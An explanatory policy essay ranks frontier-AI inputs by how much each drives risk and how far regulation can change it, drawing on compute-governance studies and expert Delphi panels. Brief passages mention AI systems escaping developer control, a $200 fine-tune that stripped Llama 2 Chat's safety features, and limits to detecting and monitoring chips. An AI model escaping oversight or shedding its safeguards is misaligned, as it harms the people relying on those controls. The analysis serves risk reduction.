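# Which Inputs to Frontier AI Matter Most for Risk, and Which Can Policy Change?

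## Two questions about any input: how much it drives risk and how far policy can change it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A government worried about the dangers of these models can restrict the chips, the training material or the finished model, or it can try to change how the companies behave. To choose among these options, it has to judge separately how much changing each input would reduce the danger and how far it could change that input.

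### The inputs

Here, an input is anything whose amount or quality affects what frontier systems can do or how safely developers build them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power, data and specialised labour as the main requirements. Acquiring enough of them to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

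The inputs to training are computing power (compute), data access, algorithms and talent. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. During pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Analysts count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary pieces of arithmetic. Data access refers to the material a developer can obtain and use for training. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model, and talent refers to the people who devise those methods.

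Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the model's network. These weights are also an input to whatever anyone builds on them. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen material. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights. Some of a model's abilities can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

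Developer norms are the shared expectations and voluntary commitments about how AI companies test, secure and release their models. They differ from the other inputs because they govern how companies use those inputs, including whether a developer filters its data, how well it guards its weights and when it holds a model back. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such efforts were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

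How far policy can change an input also depends on the stage at which developers use it. Bengio and colleagues call pre-training "particularly sensitive" to policies on compute and training data. Data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning use a lot of human labour, so wages and rules on cross-border contracting matter more there.

### Three routes to harm

An input can have several causal weights, because "AI risk" covers dangers that arise in different ways. One is misuse by small groups, such as a criminal gang or a few people who want to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Another danger is use by a rival state for cyberattacks or military advantage. A third is loss of control inside a developer, where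 a system escapes the company's direction, possibly before any outsider has access to it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends nonproliferation to keep weaponizable AI capabilities from rogue actors. For rivalry between great powers, it recommends economic and military competitiveness as well as deterrence, which depends on destabilising AI projects being relatively easy to sabotage.

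How much the security of model weights matters depends on the route to harm. A gang that could never train a frontier model can still run a stolen or downloaded one, so security matters a great deal for misuse. A rival state with its own data centres and researchers needs the weights less, since it could train a model itself. Security against outsiders does almost nothing about a model that goes wrong in the hands of its lawful owner. Testing and monitoring address that risk more directly, and they depend on developer norms.

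The same input can even reduce one risk while increasing another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that racing could trigger a war between great powers and increases the risk of losing control of the system, though it takes no position on how likely loss of control is. If that is right, extra compute for one country's developers might protect the country against a rival's lead while making it more likely to lose control of its own systems.

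### Causal weight

Causal weight is how much a stated risk would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories of causation based on such interventions. Very roughly, they hold that C is a cause of E if changing C in the right way would change E. The change must be "surgical", meaning that it affects E only through C. A drug trial can fail this test if patients recover because receiving treatment encourages them, even though the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, an export ban on chips might alter the risk of conflict by damaging relations between two governments. That effect belongs in an assessment of the ban but not in the causal weight of chips.

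A correlation between an input and harm is a poor guide to what would happen if policy changed that input. The AI companies with the most compute also tend to have the most staff, money and users, so harmful incidents could rise with compute even if much of the effect came from the number of users. A correlated input can still be useful for prediction, and some laws use training compute this way, as a proxy for which models deserve scrutiny.

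Epidemiologists have used an interventionist definition of cause since at least 1957, when Abraham Lilienfeld defined a cause of a disease as a factor whose reduction reduces the disease (quoted in an *Educational note* on types of causes). They have also had to deal with a confusion between how much a cause contributes and whether it is necessary. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) retells an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights in a house need a bulb, wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Without any one of the five there is no light, so each is 100 percent responsible and the causes add up to 500 percent. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes the tuberculosis bacterium as a necessary cause that is insufficient alone, since overcrowding or other conditions must also be present.

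A frontier AI model needs compute, data and algorithms, and cannot exist without all three. But from the fact that an input is essential, a regulator can infer very little about the effect of a realistic change to it. Cutting the wire to a lamp puts out the light, while fitting a slightly thinner wire probably makes no difference. Because the inputs work only in combination, nobody can divide the risk into separate shares for each and expect them to sum to the whole.

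Wensink and colleagues give another example, phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly process an amino acid found in food. All ordinary diets contain the amino acid, so genes explain the whole difference between people who have the disease and people who do not. But diet is just as much a cause, and doctors treat the disease by changing the patient's diet. Similarly, if every leading developer used the same published algorithms, algorithms would explain none of the difference in risk between them, even though no developer would have a model without algorithms.

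### Malleability

The gene and the diet are equal as causes, but a doctor can change only the diet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more extreme example of the moon, which causes the tides but which nobody can move. Malleability is how far a given regulator can change an input within a stated time, after people have adapted to the rule. It has four parts.

How far policy can change an input depends first on legal authority, because a ministry can bind companies on its own territory but often has little power over a laboratory abroad. The regulator must also be able to observe the input and exclude people from it. Large shipments of chips leave more traces than copying a file does, which is one reason governance researchers have focused so much on compute. A rule also needs political support, both to pass and to be enforced against a company with influential friends. Durability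 is how much of the change lasts after companies and foreign governments have had time to respond.

Strength in one of these four parts does not make up for lacking another. A regulator with full legal power over an input it cannot see has almost no control over it, and an average score across the four parts would hide this. Malleability can also be one-way: once a developer has published a model's weights, which can take just an afternoon, no government can reliably recall every copy.

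### Multiplying the two

For small changes, causal weight and malleability combine by multiplication:

risk reduction ≈ (change in risk per unit of input) × (change in input per unit of policy)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that some risk stands at 100 points. Removing input A would cut it by 60 points, but policy can remove only 5 percent of A, so regulating A cuts the risk by 3 points. Removing input B would cut the risk by only 20 points, but policy can remove half of B, so regulating B cuts it by 10. An analyst who looked only at how much each input drives risk would regulate A and get less than a third of the reduction that B offers.

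Suppose developers find a replacement for B that restores half of the lost effect. B's benefit falls to 5 points, which is still more than A's. Assuming A has no replacement, B would rank below A only if replacements for B restored more than 70 percent of the effect. The ranking also depends on malleability, since a regulator who found a way to reach a sixth of A would gain 10 points from it.

Replacing a restricted input with something else is called substitution, and it differs from evasion. A company that smuggles chips gets the restricted input back, so the policy has changed the input less than it seemed to, which counts as lower malleability. A company that finds a more efficient algorithm may stay short of chips and train the same model anyway. Causal weight doesn't include this response because it holds the other inputs fixed, so the analyst has to subtract the effect of substitution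 separately, and only once.

### Where multiplication fails

The formula assumes that risk changes linearly with an input. This approximation is usually fair for small changes but bad for large ones. In the invented example, reaching 5 percent of A removes 5 percent of its 60 points, or 3 points, only if every part of A is equally dangerous. If the companies that comply first were already the more careful ones, the gain will be smaller.

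Thresholds are a worse problem. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text, then tested how many of the biographical facts each model could reproduce. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30 percent of the mixture or less. When they made up 40 percent, its accuracy jumped to 80 percent. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20 percent share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had trained on each biography about 200 times.

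Gu and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it most reduces prediction errors. Below a certain share of the training mixture, memorising the biographies reduces errors too little to justify the capacity. If the threshold for some kind of material were between 30 and 40 percent, a regulator who cut its share from 40 to 30 percent would get nearly all the reduction in risk, and a further cut to 20 percent would add nothing. A single figure for "change in risk per unit of input" would describe neither cut. Larger models begin to learn at lower shares, so a limit that works for one generation may fail for the next. The experiments used small models that memorised facts about imaginary people, though a similar jump appeared when models were taught to calculate slopes. How far the result carries over to dangerous knowledge in frontier models is uncertain.

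Multiplication also fails when inputs need each other, since the effect of changing one then depends on how much of the other is present. Research compute, which AI companies spend on experiments, and the labour of researchers may be such a pair. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

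Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour, and F combines compute and labour into research effort. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for waste when many people work in parallel, and θ sets the scale. The outcome depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in F. When σ is above 1, compute and labour can largely replace each other. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can add, and at 0, additional labour without additional compute adds nothing.

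Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute directly, the estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

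It is hard to choose between the two results. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate a lot, which should not have happened if the simpler model were right. But Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, relying on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that this assumption could badly distort the estimate based on experiments.

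The disagreement matters for judging how much compute drives risk, particularly the risk of loss of control. Suppose that AI systems become able to do all the work of AI researchers, so that labour is no longer scarce. If σ and φ + λ are both above 1, algorithms could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips, and a cap on compute would not prevent it. If σ is below 1, explosive improvement requires φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, and the cap would constrain progress. More recent models have not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, data and three uses of compute (experiments, training and running models) as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that bottleneck to future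 work.

### Importance and changeability in public health

Public health planners have long rated causes on two similar scales. Their best-known framework, PRECEDE-PROCEED, grew out of a scheme for cost-benefit evaluation that Lawrence Green published in 1974. The first half took the name PRECEDE in a 1980 textbook, and Green and Marshall Kreuter added PROCEED, which covers policy, regulation and organisation, in 1991. *The PRECEDE-PROCEED Model*, a website on the framework's history, recommends starting with people's quality of life and working backwards through its causes, looking at each level for the "most important and changeable" ones.

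A campaign in the Australian state of Victoria used this method. *Development and evaluation of a youth mental health community awareness campaign* (Wright, McGorry and colleagues, 2006) describes an effort to get people aged 12 to 25 earlier treatment for depression and psychosis. Wright and colleagues chose which problems to target by their causal importance, how common they were and how changeable they were. They selected recognising the illness and seeking help, partly because earlier campaigns had changed both. They expected recognition to change faster because it takes only knowledge, whereas seeking help takes a change in behaviour. They gave the delivery of treatment lower priority, despite its importance, because other health services were already working on it.

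Phillips, Rolley and Davidson (2012), in *Developing Targeted Health Service Interventions Using the PRECEDE-PROCEED Model*, describe a similar ranking for patients recovering from a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The lack of evidence-based nursing guidelines ranked near the top on both scales, and writing such guidelines became part of the plan. More recently, Said and Peters (2025), in *A practical guide to mapping behaviour change objectives for health promotion interventions*, cite ratings that score each cause from 1 to 3 on its effect on the population and on how easily it can change. They note that survey data can help show which causes are relevant, but judging how easily they can change still takes expertise in behaviour change.

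A useful example for AI policy comes from Dutch primary care. In *Factors influencing the adoption, implementation, and continuation of physical activity interventions*, Huijg, Crone and colleagues (2013) studied why exercise programmes that work in trials so often fail to take hold in ordinary practice. They listed 89 factors and asked 44 experts to rate each one for importance and changeability. In a second round, 37 of the experts re-rated the changeability of the 37 most important factors.

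In the first round, Huijg and colleagues asked how much influence each expert personally had over a factor. The experts agreed that a factor was changeable in only two of 89 cases. The second round asked about changeability in general, and the experts agreed on 24 of the 37 factors. They rated 23 as changeable and one, the money available for introducing a programme, as not. Important factors were not always rated changeable. Three factors ranked among the most important at every stage: whether a practice could afford the programme, whether patients could get access to it and whether staff had time to deliver it. The experts agreed that the first could be changed but reached no such agreement on the other two.

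These are opinions, and an expert's rating of importance is much weaker evidence of causal weight than an intervention would be. The pattern of disagreement is still informative. In the first round, researchers, policy makers, managers, advisers and care professionals differed significantly on the changeability of around half the factors, but on only 21 of 267 ratings of importance. Care professionals generally saw more room for change than the others did. Some groups had only a handful of members, so the comparison is exploratory, but Huijg and colleagues plausibly suggest that the groups differed because people in different jobs have influence over different things. A trade ministry, a data protection authority and the board of an AI company also have influence over different things, so a rating of malleability means little unless we know which of them would act.

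## The 2024 comparison that ranked compute as easiest to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an influential comparison of AI inputs, rates only how easy they are to govern, whereas the Dutch experts rated both importance and changeability. It scores compute, data, algorithms, talent and trained models on four properties, and compute gets the top rating on all four.

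### Importance and feasibility

Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute strongly affects what frontier models can do and that governments could monitor and restrict it. These claims correspond roughly to causal weight and malleability.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute's importance largely on the recent history of AI. The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Cheaper hardware explains little of this growth. The performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers train on, doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is at most a 90-fold increase over thirteen years. Developers got most of the rest by paying for ever larger clusters of chips, and they kept paying because their models kept improving. Sastry and colleagues also cite scaling laws,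 which describe how a model's prediction errors fall in a regular pattern as its training compute grows, though these laws do not always predict how well a model will do at a particular task.

This evidence concerns capability and impact in general, whereas causal weight concerns a stated risk. It also doesn't put compute, data and algorithms on a common scale, which would take separate evidence on how much each contributes to progress. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis is also biased toward finding compute important, because they consider only deep learning, the unusually compute-intensive approach behind today's leading systems. They think this focus is justified because deep learning dominates the field.

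The feasibility claim is about what is technically possible. Society could monitor and restrict compute, they write, "should it choose to do so".

### The four properties

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find an input in use. The chips that train a frontier model need a large building, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage and cooling. An outsider who finds the building still can't tell which models are inside. To learn that, they would need the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, and to separate AI work from the data centre's other work.

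An input is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can cut off other users, even by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once published, because anyone who has downloaded a file can easily copy it, even after the original disappears. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

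Compute is also easy to quantify. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it communicates with other chips. Talent is much harder to compare. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and mean different things in different fields.

The fourth property is supply chain concentration, meaning that a few companies dominate the steps needed to produce an input. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Competitors cannot enter quickly, since the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

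### What the ratings show and omit

Sastry and colleagues rate the four inputs, and the trained model that comes out of them, as follows:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
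| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute ranks first however the four properties are weighted. The order of the other four inputs is much less settled, because Sastry and colleagues give no weights. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, compute scores 12, talent and trained models 7 each, and data and algorithms 6 each. But equal weights count concentration more than once, because according to the paper it also makes compute easier to detect, exclude and quantify. Adding the scores also hides low ratings, as it would with the parts of malleability. If each input is judged only by its worst rating, compute is high and the other four tie at low.

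The table has no row for causal weight, so it cannot show which input a government should regulate first. Its ratings mainly cover two parts of malleability, the ability to observe an input and the ability to exclude people from it. They leave out political support and durability, though the paper discusses elsewhere how compute could become harder to govern. The table also omits developer norms.

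The ratings also don't specify who would govern. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for lawmakers, standards bodies, international coalitions and decision-makers at AI companies. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine, but most governments have no such company on their territory, so for them a high rating for compute describes what other countries could do.

### Do analysts favour compute because it is easy to measure?

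A common objection is that compute attracts regulators because they can count it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that policymakers adopted compute thresholds, which apply rules to models trained with more than a set number of operations, to make AI "administratively legible". It draws on James Scott's idea that states simplify a messy reality to administer it, as France did after its revolution when it replaced local measures with standard units. Hooker (2024) asks whether crossing a given level of compute changes the risk at all.

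The paper also has a possible conflict of interest, because several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which might prefer some kinds of regulation to others. Heim, Anderljung and two co-authors raise this themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, and call the suspicion "healthy".

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the most direct reply. They argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, can be measured early, and can be verified by outsiders. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy and recommend it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues also expect direct tests of capability to allow better-targeted rules as the science improves.

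The objection applies most strongly to thresholds, which use compute only as a proxy to sort models. A limit on chips changes the amount of compute available, so the limit's value depends on how much compute contributes to risk, regardless of how easy compute is to count.

A single total of training compute can mislead even when used only as a filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, with its earlier GPT-4o. A small amount of reasoning training raised scores on science and mathematics tests substantially, while the same compute spent on further pre-training would have gained almost nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it more compute when it answers, which a count of training operations does not include.

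Compute's ease of measurement may also bias the evidence for its importance. Researchers can plot a model's performance against the number of operations used to train it, but they have no comparable unit for talent. The lack of a scaling law for talent is therefore weak evidence that talent matters less than compute.

### Small models, falling costs and the risks of control

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge cases where compute governance fails. AlphaFold 2 outperformed humans at predicting the shapes of proteins, yet training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A similarly small model that helped design pathogens would escape rules aimed at giant clusters. Changes made after training can take even less compute. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and the model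 then answered most requests for harmful information.

Each year a developer also needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, and each operation costs less. Sastry and colleagues reply that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the few developers with the most compute will probably still build the most capable ones, and regulators can reach those developers through their chips.

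This is more reassuring for some routes to harm than for others. In a contest between states, the lead matters, so control over the largest clusters remains valuable even as costs fall. Loss of control over AI may also appear first in the most capable models. But a criminal group only needs a model good enough for its purpose, and such a model becomes cheaper every year no matter who leads.

Compute governance could also do harm. Monitoring cloud customers might expose personal information or trade secrets, and central control over chips could entrench powerful companies or help an authoritarian government suppress dissent. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough compute for a training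 run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million at the time, so few users would notice controls at that scale. But the exemption makes the problem of small models worse, because it covers the computing they run on.

### From chip makers to end users

Governability looks different when the question is which companies or people a rule should bind. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the path from a chip to a harm into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that complement or enable them, and end users.

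Seven design factors help a lawmaker choose among these targets:

- whether to prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards
- whether to weaken attackers or strengthen defences
- how a rule affects the concentration of power
- how far upstream it acts
- whether anyone can enforce it
- who can prevent the harm most cheaply
- whether regulation is the right tool at all

The factors often conflict. Encouraging open-weight models, for example, spreads power more widely but makes rules harder to enforce.

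Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions further upstream are blunter, because the people there know less about how AI will be used. A chip maker cannot tell whether its chips will be used for climate modelling or weapons development, so an export ban obstructs both. A company running an application can forbid one use, such as generating political advertisements, and still allow the others. Upstream rules therefore suit harms that are recognisable without context, but they concede that such harms are rare. Even detailed knowledge of viruses, for example, can help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist.

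Bluntness is a drawback that neither causal weight nor malleability captures. Two rules might reduce a risk by the same amount while one of them blocks far more medical research. Bluntness is also only a tendency, since rules at the same stage can differ a lot in how blunt they are. Sastry and colleagues, for example, discuss selling chips that can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others. Buyers could still use them for small jobs but would struggle to link them into a cluster for frontier training. No such chips existed when Heim and colleagues wrote their summary.

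Regulating specific downstream uses also requires someone to monitor how people use AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that this cannot prevent the worst harms. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, which makes it hard to find, and people who steal the weights are unlikely to obey rules on their use. Curl and Rozenshtein agree that chips and cloud services become more useful targets for regulation when the culprit is anonymous or abroad. Cloud providers can also cut off a customer immediately, much as a bank can freeze an account.

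Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that they draw heavily on the 2024 paper to explain why chips are governable, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. They add more on data, describing data brokers and data-labelling companies as relatively concentrated, with two labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, serving about a dozen frontier developers. Data scores low on supply chain concentration in the 2024 table. Both descriptions can be right, because the single rating for "data" covers both public web pages, which anyone can scrape, and expert-written training examples, which come from far fewer suppliers.

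Curl and Rozenshtein also note that US limits on collecting or selling data may face demanding constitutional review, because the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The problem with developer norms is more that they are hard to observe. An official can check whether chips crossed a border much more easily than whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises.

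The map has no scores, so it cannot replace the 2024 ranking. It does show durability as a weakness of chip controls. Curl and Rozenshtein expect these controls to become less effective the more governments use them. Restrictions give buyers a reason to find other suppliers and developers a reason to find ways to use fewer chips.

### The four properties in 2026

Later work on hardware verification mostly keeps the same properties but makes the high ratings depend on scale and time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips. It still describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but treats supply chain concentration as a temporary condition on which the whole approach depends.

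Regulators can already get a rough view of large-scale computing from cloud billing records and electricity meters. A tamper-resistant counter on the chip itself could help check the figures a developer reports, but it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The supply chain would have to stay concentrated for the roughly five and a half to eight years before such counters were common. Until then, compute is harder to quantify in practice than in principle. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

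Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one public analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

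Developers may also stop needing a single large site. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Ansari warns that if they can, frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade.

The case for excludability is stronger. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that this would still work if dangerous models needed fewer chips. Their proposal covers specialised AI chips but not consumer GPUs. They expect production to remain concentrated in the coming years, which is more optimistic than Ansari's warning of a closing window, though the two views may concern different periods.

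Neither study rates data, algorithms or talent again, so neither overturns the order in the 2024 table. Political will remains the larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical limits and note that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop a scheme before technical limits do. Ansari rates political feasibility separately for one mechanism, a system that would let an authority disable chips remotely. He rates the engineering as needing further research and development, but puts political feasibility lower, as speculative, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off.

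## Expert panels that rated effectiveness and feasibility separately

The 2024 comparison of inputs left political support out of its table. Other researchers have asked experts about political support and about how well particular policies would work. Most used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s.

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire without knowing who gave which answers. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings and the reasons for them, and the experts then keep or revise their own ratings. After two or three rounds, less of the remaining disagreement should come from misread questions. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict an eminent colleague. But a panel that agrees may still be wrong, since its members have often read the same papers.

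### What the ratings measure

Effectiveness and feasibility ratings resemble causal weight and malleability, but they describe policies rather than inputs. An expert might rate a limit on chip sales as ineffective because she thinks chips matter little to the danger, or because she thinks they matter a great deal but buyers would smuggle them. The first reason concerns causal weight and the second concerns malleability, and her rating doesn't show which she had in mind. An analyst who treated the rating as a causal weight and then multiplied it by malleability could count the smuggling twice.

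The marks are also hard to combine with each other. On a five-point scale, 4 is better than 2 but need not mean twice the reduction in risk. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combine separate ratings in a weighted sum:

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

Here M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are their weights. They tried the method on three harms that generative AI could cause through the media. For one of these, political manipulation, members of the public had proposed 31 measures, which can be combined in about two billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given set of measures were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scored the difference.

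With equal weights, the search picked only a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction had the most weight, it picked a long and varied list. The outcome therefore depends largely on the weights. Adding the scores also lets a cheap and popular measure score well even if it does nothing to reduce the harm, whereas multiplying them would give it a score of zero. Barnett and colleagues say that M reflects perceived harm reduction, and they propose using the method to decide which policies deserve proper evaluation.

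### The RAND panel of early 2025

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to rate how well 11 categories of legal and policy measures could encourage behaviour that makes an AI-caused catastrophe less likely. The study ran in three rounds in January and February 2025.

The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that don't need the federal government. One is a safe harbour that would protect researchers from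 legal action when they look for flaws in AI systems.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, reports that experts rated the measures' effectiveness at changing behaviour at an average of 3.3 for developers, 3.0 for non-malicious users and 2.3 for malicious users. The summary gives the number of experts as 16, which may be how many finished all three rounds.

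The order of these averages is plausible. A company with offices, investors and a reputation has reasons to follow a safety standard that a criminal with a stolen model lacks. This suggests that the measures are better suited to preventing loss of control inside a developer than misuse by outsiders. Some could still help prevent misuse despite the low score for malicious users, because a standard that leads developers to guard their models better also keeps those models from criminals.

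More importantly, the two accounts differ on whether the experts thought the measures were desirable. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts found nearly every category desirable and doubted only its feasibility, which would make politics the main obstacle. According to RAND's own summary, the panel was unsure of both desirability and feasibility, which would mean that many of the measures might not be worth adopting even if they could pass. RAND's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand.

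The panel's doubts about feasibility grew with each round. The experts may have persuaded one another, which is partly the purpose of a Delphi study. They also answered in the weeks around the change of US president on 20 January 2025, so some of the shift may have been a response to political events.

A feasibility rating is partly a forecast, and this one can now be compared with events. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, state legislatures enacted almost 150 of the more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025, though these also covered matters such as deepfakes and biased decision-making. Some states have since made safety duties compulsory for large frontier developers, and one has passed a law on independent audits. Congress has so far passed no comprehensive law, which is consistent with the panel's forecast. Mandatory measures have proved more feasible in the states than their place at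 the bottom of the panel's list would suggest, although Romanosky and colleagues had identified the states as a likely source of progress. The passage of these laws does not show whether they are effective.

### Technical and political feasibility

The results of an earlier survey, from 2024, were much more hopeful. Its 76 respondents assessed 27 measures to counter four systemic risks, meaning dangers to society as a whole. They specialised in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, and chemical and biological hazards. They judged a wide range of the measures both effective and technically feasible, and rated safety incident reporting among the highest.

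Much of the contrast with RAND comes from the word "technically". Whether an outside auditor could test a model for dangerous abilities depends on access, skills and the quality of the tests. Someone could think such testing is possible and still think a legislature would not force companies to admit the auditor, because that depends on votes and lobbying.

The two groups of experts also rated different things. The 2024 survey listed particular safety practices, while RAND asked about legal and policy tools for encouraging good behaviour, which adds a step that can fail. The RAND panel was smaller, entirely American and convened later. Because of these differences, nobody can tell from the two results how much of the gap is due to politics. Finding out would require one panel to rate the same measures on both kinds of feasibility.

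Even a measure that is technically feasible and has become law can fall short. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes important limits to this duty. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason. Experts who rate incident reporting as effective are probably assuming that companies will report incidents.

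### Desirable policies that experts thought unlikely

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi run in Europe, a version of the method meant more to bring out disagreement than to settle it. It surveyed 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and others in mid-2024. Twenty-two people responded in the first round and 19 in the second, including 12 who took part in both. The second round asked new questions and did not invite anyone to revise earlier answers, so the results are closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi study.

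Ojanen and colleagues had experts rate how desirable and how probable several future outcomes were, and found a gap between the two ratings. Of the respondents, 86 percent thought strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 were desirable, but only 28 percent thought they were likely. Severe safety restrictions on ever larger and more capable models, including open-source ones, seemed desirable to 48 percent and unlikely to 46 percent. Eighty-one percent expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

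These scales correspond less closely to causal weight and malleability than RAND's do. People can want a policy for reasons other than its effect on risk, such as fairness or democratic principle. A policy can also be improbable only because nobody powerful is pushing for it, even though a determined government could carry it out. A regulator deciding whether to push for a policy needs to know what would happen if it tried, so a forecast that assumes it won't try is of little help.

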